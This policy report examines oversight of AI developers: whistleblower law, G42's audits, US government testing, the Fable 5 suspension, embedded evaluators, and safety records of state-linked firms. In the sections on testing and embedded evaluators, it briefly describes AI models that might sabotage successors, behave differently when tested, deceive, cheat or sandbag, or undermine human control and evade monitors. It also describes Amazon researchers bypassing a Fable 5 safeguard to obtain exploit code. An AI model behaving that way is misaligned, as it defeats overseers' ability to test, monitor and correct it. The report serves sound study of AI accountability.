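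G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had held leadership posts at Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024). The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, cited documents it had reviewed. Holding posts at a subsidiary doesn't show that Xiao worked on Project Raven or knew what had happened to Stroud. Gallagher also wrote the letter, in January 2024, to ask the US Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, so he had no reason to play down the connection.

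### US contractors and intelligence staff

Americans who do secret work for their government have more legal protection than Stroud had, but that protection weakens as the work gets closer to intelligence.

A fairly strong law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers ordinary defence contractors. It bars them from punishing an employee for reporting a breach of the law connected with their Pentagon contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee can report to a member of Congress, to company managers who investigate misconduct, or to an inspector general, an official who investigates a government department from within. If the company retaliates, the inspector general investigates, and the department can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. If the department refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue in federal court.

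The law excludes intelligence agencies. It also excludes contractors' employees if they report on an intelligence agency's activities or discovered the problem while working for one. The NSA is part of the Defense Department but is also an intelligence agency, so the law may not protect its contractors' employees. Two engineers at the same AI company could find the same fault in the same model and have different rights because one of them found it while working on an NSA contract.

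Congress extended a separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, to intelligence contractors in 2018. It prohibits retaliation against people who report dangers or wrongdoing to approved recipients, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. But it leaves enforcement to the president, so a contractor who loses a job can't simply sue the employer under it.

Employees may also find it hard to challenge the loss of a clearance. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court decided that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal. Egan was not a whistleblower, but judges have since been very reluctant to second-guess decisions about clearances, even when an employee alleges retaliation.

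President Obama tried to fill part of this gap in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids officials from using clearance decisions as reprisals. An employee who loses an internal appeal can ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend that the agency restore the clearance, but the agency's head makes the decision.

The available figures on outcomes are discouraging. The intelligence community's inspector general examined 190 complaints of reprisal at six agencies but abandoned the study before publishing it, The Daily Beast reported in 2018. The agencies had decided in the whistleblower's favour once, and that case took 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints may have been weak, but even if only one complaint in ten was justified, the agencies failed to uphold most of the justified ones.

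Inspectors general are also less independent than they look. President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. An American engineer still has more places to report a danger than one in Abu Dhabi, because Congress can investigate without the president's permission. But the intelligence committees depend on the agencies for much of what they know, and usually only their members and cleared staff can see the evidence.

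### Laws for AI employees

California has gone further than any other American state to protect AI workers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. METR notes that this makes the framework's promises legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

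SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed a year earlier, defined employees more broadly, according to Transformer. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

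An older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, covers part of the gap. It bars employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a violation of the law to a government agency or inside the company (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). It also bars them from adopting rules that stop employees from reporting. Since a breach of a published framework can now be a breach of state law, this law may protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports one.

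If Core42 moved to the United States and employed people in California, its ban on unauthorised contact with regulators would probably conflict with section 1102.5. The move would give much less protection to an engineer who stayed in Abu Dhabi.

Bullock and Arnold also warn against a law that protects reports only when a company has broken its own policy, because companies could then reduce their exposure by writing weaker policies. They want governments to set up a secure office with the expertise to handle AI disclosures. They expect that without one, nobody would be clearly responsible for acting on a warning.

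A federal law would help employees outside California. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has some support from both parties. It would protect employees who report substantial and specific dangers from AI, even if no law had been broken. According to Transformer, the bill was unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was concentrating on stopping states from regulating AI. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

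The European Union has had a broad whistleblowing directive since 2019, and its AI Act extends protection to people who report breaches of the act. The EU has also launched a secure tool for reports about AI. But the directive leaves national security to the member states and does not override their rules on classified information. The AI Act does not cover systems that a state uses solely for military, defence or national security purposes. As a result, an engineer who builds military AI for the French state has to rely mainly on French law, while one who builds chatbots in Paris has strong protection.

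### A failed test goes missing

An engineer preparing a new model for release finds an old test result in which the model gave working instructions for attacking a water plant's control system. Her manager left the result out of the file that the safety committee used to approve the model, and the launch is two weeks away.

At a private developer in California, she could first use the company's anonymous channel. The company's own policy might help her. Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that their policies explicitly cover misleading statements to outsiders about AI capabilities, while xAI's covers only breaches of the law. If the company did nothing, she could go to the state attorney general. SB 53 would protect her if her job involved managing serious risks and the danger was great enough. If she worked on another team, she would have to argue that the missing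 result broke a law, for instance because the company had promised in its framework to give the committee all test results.

The attorney general could seek a fine, but might not understand the test or act before the launch. If the employee went to a journalist, she would have much weaker protection. OpenAI, for example, has confidentiality clauses that can restrict public disclosures. If she was on an H-1B visa and the company fired her, she might have to leave the country long before a court heard her case. She would still have a lawyer, a public court and a state official outside the company's control.

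At an American contractor that adapts models for an intelligence agency, a test result that reveals a danger could be classified. An employee who disclosed it to California's attorney general or a journalist could then be committing a crime, even if the company had broken its own safety framework. Her safest choice would be to report it to the agency's inspector general, who could investigate and inform Congress but could not normally order the agency to stop using the model.

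Her manager could retaliate without firing her, by taking her off the project or telling the security office that she had looked at files she didn't need. The agency might then suspend her clearance, and she could spend years trying to prove that her report was the reason. Her colleagues might see only that she had broken a security rule, which could be true if she had gone looking for other missing results, as Stroud did.

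At a company with G42's rules, the employee in the Abu Dhabi case could report the missing result without giving her name to anyone, and the Review Committee can halt a project. If her manager had acted alone to meet a deadline, G42's leaders might welcome the report. But anonymity offers little protection if only five people have seen the result and the other four knew about the omission.

The employee would have far fewer options if a senior security official wanted the model. Her company's rules would not allow her to approach a regulator without permission, and talking to a journalist could expose her to prosecution. She might tell Microsoft's Brad Smith, which should be less risky than telling an outsider because he is a G42 director. But he is not one of G42's published reporting channels.

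If she was a foreigner, she could also resign, go home and contact her own government, much as Stroud did, but an Emirati engineer would have no second government to contact. By the time a foreigner did this, the model would probably be in use, and she would have no copy of the test unless she had broken the company's rules to make one.

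## Can outsiders test the models?

If people outside the company had also tested the water-plant model, the manager could not have buried the result by leaving it out of a file. That is the main attraction of external evaluation. But a tester on someone else's payroll is not necessarily independent. A developer can choose a friendly tester, hand over only part of the evidence, keep the report secret or ignore it. Four questions decide how independent a test is:

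1. Who picks the tester?
2. What access does the tester get?
3. Who sees the result?
4. Who can act on it?

Outside tests differ most in how much access the tester gets. A tester with an ordinary account can find out how a model behaves for customers. A tester with a copy that has no safeguards can find out what the model would do for someone who had bypassed them. To learn whether the developer ignored a warning during training, a tester needs to read internal records and talk to staff.

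### G42's promised audits

When G42 launched its safety framework in February 2025, it promised "annual external reviews", according to PR Newswire. In its October report, G42 called them "annual external governance audits". A governance audit checks whether a company followed its own procedures, so an auditor could pass G42 without running a model. Such an audit would still be useful, because an auditor who compared the safety committee's files with the original test results would notice if a result was missing from the files.

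The first yearly audit should have taken place by February 2026. The October report doesn't name an auditor, and G42's web summary of the framework doesn't mention a completed audit. G42 also plans to align with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard, but G42 has not said it will seek certification.

G42's rules require "independent teams" to test its riskiest models, but the company doesn't say whether these teams come from outside. It also mentions third parties attacking its safeguards but doesn't name them.

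G42's promises on auditing go further than those of much of the industry. It has promised both internal and external audits, while Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers they compared a score of zero for internal audit. But G42 will presumably choose and pay the external auditor, and only its own managers and board can act on the findings. Microsoft, a shareholder with a board seat, is well placed to ask for the audit report but has no obvious duty to publish it.

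### Advisers, a foundation and two leaderboards

There is no public sign that METR or SaferAI, which advised G42 on the framework, has tested a G42 model. We can't tell from their advice whether G42 follows the rules.

G42 has also set up the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi with Microsoft and the university MBZUAI. G42 expects it to become one of the world's largest institutes for research on responsible AI, and describes it as "constructed to be independent from its founders". Its independence depends on who appoints its directors and whether the founders can cut off its money, and G42's report covers neither. The foundation's stated purposes are to do research, improve industry practice and bring in poorer countries, and they do not include testing G42's models.

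Under a heading about its role in "independent AI evaluation", G42 describes two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score:

- **MEDIC** ranks medical models on five areas, including clinical safety and ethics. M42, a health company linked to G42, developed it.
- **AraGen** ranks models on the quality of their Arabic answers. It uses a scoring method that G42 developed itself, covering six qualities such as correctness, honesty and harmlessness.

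These leaderboards are useful, especially in Arabic, where good tests are scarce. But G42 also helps build Jais, an Arabic language model, so it has a commercial interest in the field it is evaluating. The leaderboards also don't cover biological weapons or cyberattacks, the two dangers in G42's framework.

### Testing without permission

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so the developer does not choose the tester. A university laboratory in Brazil could test K2 Think V2 or one of the Falcon models and publish its findings, and the developer could not stop it or edit the paper.

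G42 allows open release only at its lowest security level, for models with no significant security risk. Outsiders can therefore check whether G42 was right that a released model poses no significant risk, but they can't use open releases to test the models G42 considers dangerous.

If outsiders found something alarming, it would be too late to withdraw the model, but the finding might embarrass the developer into being more careful next time.

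### Government testers in the United States

Most American government testing of AI goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in addition to earlier partnerships. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

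Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the models can do, including tasks they would otherwise refuse.

Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. This makes sense because testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires comparing its answers with the correct ones, which are secret. But it also means that outside scientists can't check the work. The May announcement gave the number of evaluations but not their findings. The Commerce Department took down a page about the new agreements soon after publishing it, according to The Cairo Review.

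CAISI can't block a release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) suggests that CAISI's reviews could still influence how and when models come out.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave security agencies a larger part. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process has four steps:

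1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA lead the development of classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
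4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get the model early, so that they can use it to protect important computer systems.

Taking part is voluntary. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed 90 days of access, and that the order doesn't address what officials might do if a developer declines. Participation may be less voluntary in practice, as the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access regardless of the order's terms.

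The rules are secret. The Next Web reported that the White House finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it. Officials share the threshold for covered models with developers only "as appropriate". The framework isn't classified, so the White House is withholding it by choice. The order doesn't require publication, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the details will go only to a select group of companies that may choose to take part.

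Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, since a developer could train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions it had seen. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because the government, like G42, could publish simple totals without helping hackers. Outsiders can't tell whether a newly released model passed the government's tests, failed them or never took them.

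### When the tester wants the capability

The NSA protects American government networks and also breaks into foreign ones. The Cairo Review cites reports that the agency was already using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable hacking model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA is therefore a customer for such models, and its director also decides which models are dangerously good at hacking.

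Two testers could both measure a model accurately and still give opposite advice because they work for different institutions. If a civilian laboratory discovered that a new model could find unknown flaws in the software of internet routers, it would have good reason to warn the manufacturers and ask the developer for stronger safeguards. An intelligence agency that made the same discovery might prefer to keep the flaws for its own operations. It might ask for a copy of the model without the safeguards, or urge the developer to delay the public release so that rivals don't get the same ability.

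An agency that plans to use a model can sometimes test it at least as well as a tester with no such plans. The NSA probably knows more than anyone else about what makes a hacking tool effective, and an agency that will rely on a model has a strong interest in learning when it fails. It makes sense to trust such an agency's measurements more than its recommendations.

As counterweights, the June order involves civilian agencies in designing the tests and sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and distribute fixes. But the NSA's director still decides which models the process covers.

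The Pentagon also has a double role, as a user and prospective tester of models. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, have agreed to let it use their models in classified systems, the Washington Examiner reports. The White House's cyber office was drafting rules under which the Pentagon would safety-test models before federal, state or local governments could use them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

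Congress recognised this kind of conflict long before AI. In 1983 it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office is separate from the services that buy the weapons, and it reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying this would save about $300 million a year.

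The effect on AI testing is hard to measure because AI is usually one part of a larger system, such as a drone or a targeting network. At the least, the office has fewer people to design trials, watch them and question a contractor's figures, just as the Pentagon is buying much more AI. The armed services still run their own tests, but they also want the equipment they are testing.

If an Emirati security agency tested a G42 model that it wanted to use, Sheikh Tahnoon could have authority over the developer, the tester and the customer.

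### The Fable 5 restriction

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after the model had gone on sale to the public on 9 June. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners at the same time. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

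Researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a way around one of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

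The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, even its small and much older Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

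This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. The government has not published its own version, and the evidence remains secret, so the public cannot check whether Anthropic is right. If it is, officials took a widely used product off the market for more than two weeks over a finding that their own testers might have called minor.

The government also used export controls, which are an awkward tool here because they determine who may receive a technology, not whether it is safe, and an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of these controls. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process "grounded in technical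 facts".

Fable 5 is the clearest recent case in which an outsider's finding took a model off the market. The finding had this effect because the people who received it had power over the developer and did not work for it. When a security establishment controls the developer, the people with power over the developer are not separate from it in this way.

Anthropic has since promised government officials earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

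### Resident evaluators

Private developers have recently begun to admit outside evaluators to their offices. The usual alternative is to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this comes too late:

- A model can do damage inside the company, for example by sabotaging its successor, long before customers see it.
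- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all its models, and not only on the model.
- A model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR, on 15 October. Its six members have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

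*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic can't veto them. But the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Before the evaluators publish, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

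Outside assessment is narrower at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to undermine human control. They will study model training, testing and use inside the company, and check whether monitors could spot plans to do this in a model's reasoning.

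Apollo also won the right to explain its working conditions in public, which it considers essential (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If a company keeps evaluators away from something important, this safeguard may let them tell readers about the restriction even when they can't describe what was withheld.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, but praises its choice of evaluators and points out that it admitted them voluntarily.

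Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticizes METR's whole role as an outside check on Anthropic. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its permission at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

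Gyges is right that METR has little authority. It can't stop a release, and a redaction could remove the most important sentence in a report. But even an evaluator with little authority can, by working inside the company, discover things that nobody outside would think to ask about, and a company that expelled one would have to explain why.

Evaluators' financial independence is another unsolved problem. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It has also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture on evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may not want to offend a leading supplier. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way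 to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

G42 has already worked with METR and could easily invite it to Abu Dhabi. Outside evaluators could probably examine G42's commercial models on much the same terms as they examine Anthropic's. To test models used for secret government work, they would need security clearances, which would let the security establishment control who tests the models, what they see and what they publish.

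### Where the law stops

All these arrangements except the Fable 5 order depend on the developer's consent. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. But the act's exclusion for systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes applies here too. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies, and it exists largely because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

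The word "exclusively" matters for a developer with both civilian and military customers. If G42 sold French banks a system for finding software flaws and gave a French intelligence service a modified copy with fewer safeguards, the act would cover the banks' version but not the intelligence service's. If the service later lent its copy to the police for ordinary criminal cases, the act would cover that use. A system sold for both civilian and military purposes is covered from the start, so a company can't avoid the act just by finding one military customer.

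A developer can, however, keep separate civilian and military products. European regulators could then examine the civilian one in detail and never see the military one, which is likely to be more dangerous. The rules for the underlying model are less clear. The exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, so a general-purpose model on the European market should still be subject to its own obligations even if some customers build weapons with it. It is much harder to say whether those obligations would apply to a model supplied only to a defence ministry.

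A developer may also use a model only internally. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the act covers such use. Running a model for a company's own staff could count as putting it into service, and the act also covers some systems outside Europe if people use their output in Europe. But the act's exceptions for scientific research and testing before release could exclude internal use. The question matters because OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and some models may never be released.

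The Commission would almost certainly have no authority over a model that G42 ran in Abu Dhabi for an Emirati intelligence service, because G42 would not have sold it in Europe and the model's purpose would be national security.

Other laws have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt work that protects national security. South Korea's AI law exempts systems used only for defence or security. California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which is clearer than the European position. But state officials have no right to inspect classified federal work.

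The table applies the four questions to each arrangement that involves testing or auditing. It leaves out the Abu Dhabi foundation and the advice that METR and SaferAI gave G42, because neither is known to have involved a test of G42's models.

| Test | Who picks the tester? | What access? | Who sees the result? | Who can act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42's yearly audits | Presumably G42 | Governance records; access to models unclear | No result in G42's 2025 report | G42's managers and board |
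| G42-linked leaderboards | G42 and M42 design the tests | Models' answers | Anyone | Each model's developer |
| Strangers with open weights | The testers themselves | The whole published model, but no internal records | Anyone, if the testers publish | Nobody can recall the model |
| CAISI agreements | The US government, with the developer's consent | Unreleased models, often without safeguards | Mainly officials and the developer | The developer |
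| June 2026 order | Security and civilian agencies, with the developer's consent | Covered models, for up to 30 days before wider release | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | The developer, unless officials use other powers |
| Amazon's test of Fable 5 | Amazon | The released model | Officials and Anthropic, which published its own account | The US government, which acted within days of the release |
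| Pentagon's operational test office | Congress created it; the defence secretary sets its staffing | Military systems in realistic trials | The defence secretary and Congress | The defence secretary and Congress |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | The public, after any redactions | Anthropic |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed topics, for a limited period | The public, after any redactions and delays | OpenAI |
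| European Commission | The Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission, which may publish | The Commission, but not over purely military or security systems |

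## Are state-owned firms more careful or less?

Too few AI developers are controlled by security establishments to compare their safety record with that of private developers. Older industries offer a better sample. Governments and private companies both run power stations, hospitals, waterworks and mines, often under the same safety laws, and researchers have counted how often each group breaks those laws.

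A state-owned enterprise is a company that a government owns or controls. Few have any connection with the security services. But a regulator that punishes one has to confront another part of the government, as a regulator of G42 would.

### What changes when the state is the owner

A private company's managers mainly have to make a profit. A state firm's managers may also have to keep prices low, create jobs and meet a production target. When these goals conflict with safety, a manager can neglect whichever one his superiors care about least and use the others as an excuse.

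Governments also tend to give the top jobs to people they trust politically. A loyal manager may be very competent but will hesitate to stop a project that his patron wants.

Money also matters less to a state firm. A private company that keeps losing money goes bankrupt, while a state firm can often expect the government to cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint".

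Regulators find it hard to punish their own government. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the Navy out of business. A fine on a public body also takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. A public body that loses in court may also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal battles over the environmental damage from its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation.

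An example with invented numbers shows how several of these weaknesses combine. Two power stations, one private and one state-owned, must each fit a filter that costs $10 million. A station without one has a 40 per cent chance of a $40 million fine, so its expected fine is $16 million. Fitting the filter also requires a shutdown, which would make the manager miss his output target and lose, without compensation, bonuses and favour worth $3 million to him. The government covers 90 per cent of the state station's extra costs, including fines.

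| | Private station | State station |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine without the filter | $16 million | $1.6 million |
| Cost of the filter | $10 million | $1 million |
| Saving from fitting it | $6 million | $0.6 million |
| Cost of missing the output target | $3 million | $3 million |
| Manager's better choice | Fit the filter | Risk the fine |

Any fine above $32.5 million would persuade the private manager. The state manager would need a fine above $100 million, 90 per cent of which the government would pay to itself. If the regulator is also reluctant to punish a state firm, so that the chance of a fine is only 20 per cent, the fine has to exceed $200 million.

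But the filter also costs the state station only $1 million. If the manager's superiors rewarded clean air instead of output, he would install it at once, with little concern for the price. A soft budget weakens the financial incentives both for and against being careful, so the wishes of the people at the top matter more. In theory, a state firm could therefore be more or less careful than a private one.

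### Power stations, hospitals and waterworks

Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities under two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used EPA records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power stations and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power stations and 18 per cent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people each. Governments owned 89 per cent of these utilities.

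The analysis adjusted for differences such as facility size, past violations, and the surrounding county's income and unemployment rate. It also compared facilities within the same state and year, because some states inspect more strictly than others.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean air rule | About 9% more likely | Yes |
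| Serious clean air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A financial penalty for a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Public facilities did worse on all four measures of compliance, but the differences were small in absolute terms. Public water utilities, for example, averaged about one extra failure to test or report every five or six years.

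The evidence that regulators go easy on public bodies is weaker, since only one of the three results is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result still counts, partly because their data cover nearly every large utility. That coverage reduces sampling error, but chance also affects which facilities get into trouble in a given year. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said of public violators that "the government is less likely to come down hard on them", but also warned against simplistic conclusions.

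There are other reasons for caution. When the researchers included every large source of air pollution, not just power stations and hospitals, the difference in compliance was no longer significant. They think this is because the wider group mixes very different kinds of plant. Public bodies may also get the hardest jobs, such as supplying water to places no company wants to serve, and the adjustments may not fully account for this.

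The study is hard to apply to AI mainly because most of the public facilities in it belonged to local governments. Konisky and Teodoro think local governments break rules partly because they struggle to raise money. A city waterworks that needs new equipment has to persuade politicians to raise water bills, while a private utility can pass the cost on to customers more easily. G42 does not have this problem, since its chairman also runs one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. The other half of their theory, about timid regulators, fits G42 much better but has less evidence behind it.

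### Former officials in Chinese companies

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) looks at who runs a company instead of who owns it. It studies 276 companies on China's stock exchanges between 2008 and 2013, in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals, metals and construction. A company counts as "connected" if its chairman, chief executive or one of their deputies had previously been mayor or vice-mayor of the company's home city, or had held an equal or higher post in provincial or central government.

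Fisman and Wang counted 1,332 deaths at work, mainly from company reports and government records. Politically connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, and the others had 0.024. After adjusting for size, profits, industry, province and state ownership, they estimated that the death rate was two to three times as high at connected companies.

Connected companies might do more dangerous work, so the researchers also looked at companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period. A company's death rate was higher in the years when it had a connected executive. This comparison rules out explanations based on permanent differences between companies, such as one having deeper mines. It doesn't prove that the connections caused the deaths, because executives don't join companies at random.

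Incompetence is not a convincing explanation either, because connected companies made higher profits. Under-reporting is also unconvincing, because the gap remained when Fisman and Wang counted only accidents that killed at least three people, which are hard to hide. If anything, powerful companies could conceal deaths more easily, which would make the true gap larger.

The researchers think the connected companies saved money on safety because inspectors left them alone. Among companies whose connections changed, the press reported major safety violations in 4.6 per cent of the years without deaths when a company had no connected executive, and in none of the years without deaths when it had one. The numbers are small enough that this difference could be chance. The same companies were fined for pollution in 7 per cent of the years when they were connected and 17 per cent of the years when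 they were not.

The protection disappeared in years with fatal accidents, when reports of violations were equally common at connected and unconnected companies, at about 16 per cent. In the 30 trading days after an accident, connected companies' share prices fell by more than 8 per cent relative to the others. The connected executive often left, but of the 26 who left in the year after a fatal accident, 19 went on to senior jobs at other companies.

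### Why an inspector looks away

Fisman and Wang explain this pattern with a simple model of an inspector's career, illustrated here with invented numbers. A company that skimps on safety has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal accident in each of two years, but improves its safety if one happens in the first year. Its chance of an accident over the two years is therefore 19 per cent. A death would do 100 points of damage to the inspector's career, so he loses 19 points on average if he ignores a company he knows is skimping.

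An inspector loses 5 points in time and trouble when he inspects an ordinary company, so the inspection is worth doing. He loses 25 points if the company's boss used to be the mayor, because the boss can make his life difficult. He therefore leaves that company alone, and its managers, expecting this, stop spending on safety.

If a death did 200 points of damage to the inspector's career, he would lose 38 points by ignoring the company, and even the former mayor should expect an inspection. Tougher career penalties for inspectors should therefore make the most difference at the best-connected companies.

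From 2005, Chinese provinces began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of safety regulators and other local officials if too many workers died in their area. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study period, the death rate then fell by 86 per cent at politically connected companies and by 30 per cent at the rest. Work was becoming safer across China, which explains some of the fall but not why connected companies improved so much more. Provinces chose when to adopt the rules, so Fisman and Wang treat this result as suggestive.

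After the rules came in, connected companies were less likely than others to be fined for pollution. Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies had begun using their influence to escape environmental rules instead.

State ownership mattered much less in this study than connections did. A larger government shareholding was not associated with a significantly higher death rate, although in some calculations it was associated with more total deaths or a greater chance of at least one. At G42, Sheikh Tahnoon is a serving official who far outranks any former vice-mayor, so an inspector would have even more reason to overlook problems. The closest equivalent to a "no promotion" rule for him would be a decision by his brother, the president.

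### State coal mines and small local mines

China's coal industry provides the best-known evidence in favour of state ownership. In official figures from the 1990s and 2000s, small township and village mines had several times as many deaths per million tonnes of coal as large state mines. A speaker at a 2004 U.S. congressional hearing said that the Chinese government had some control over safety in large state mines but almost none over small private ones, where most fatal accidents happened.

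Part of this difference comes from how people measure it. Suppose two mines each employ 1,000 miners, and one miner dies at each mine every year. The first mine uses cutting machines and produces 2 million tonnes of coal a year, while the second uses hand tools and produces 250,000. The first has 0.5 deaths per million tonnes and the second has 4, although a miner is equally likely to die in either. Deaths per employee, which Fisman and Wang used, avoid this problem.

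Size probably also brings real safety benefits. A large mine can spread the cost of ventilation, gas drainage and trained engineers over much more coal, and inspectors can visit a few large mines more easily than thousands of small ones. A large private mine would have the same advantages. Many small mines also had close ties to the local governments that were supposed to supervise them, so comparing them with state-owned mines is partly a comparison between two kinds of state involvement.

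State ownership also didn't guarantee good equipment. China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group, reported that a third of the safety equipment at the most important state mines was obsolete, even though the government was spending about 3 billion yuan a year on improvements. Good equipment is not enough by itself. Before a gas explosion killed 32 miners in Henan province in 2010, gas had been above the permitted level for 22 hours and managers had ignored the warning.

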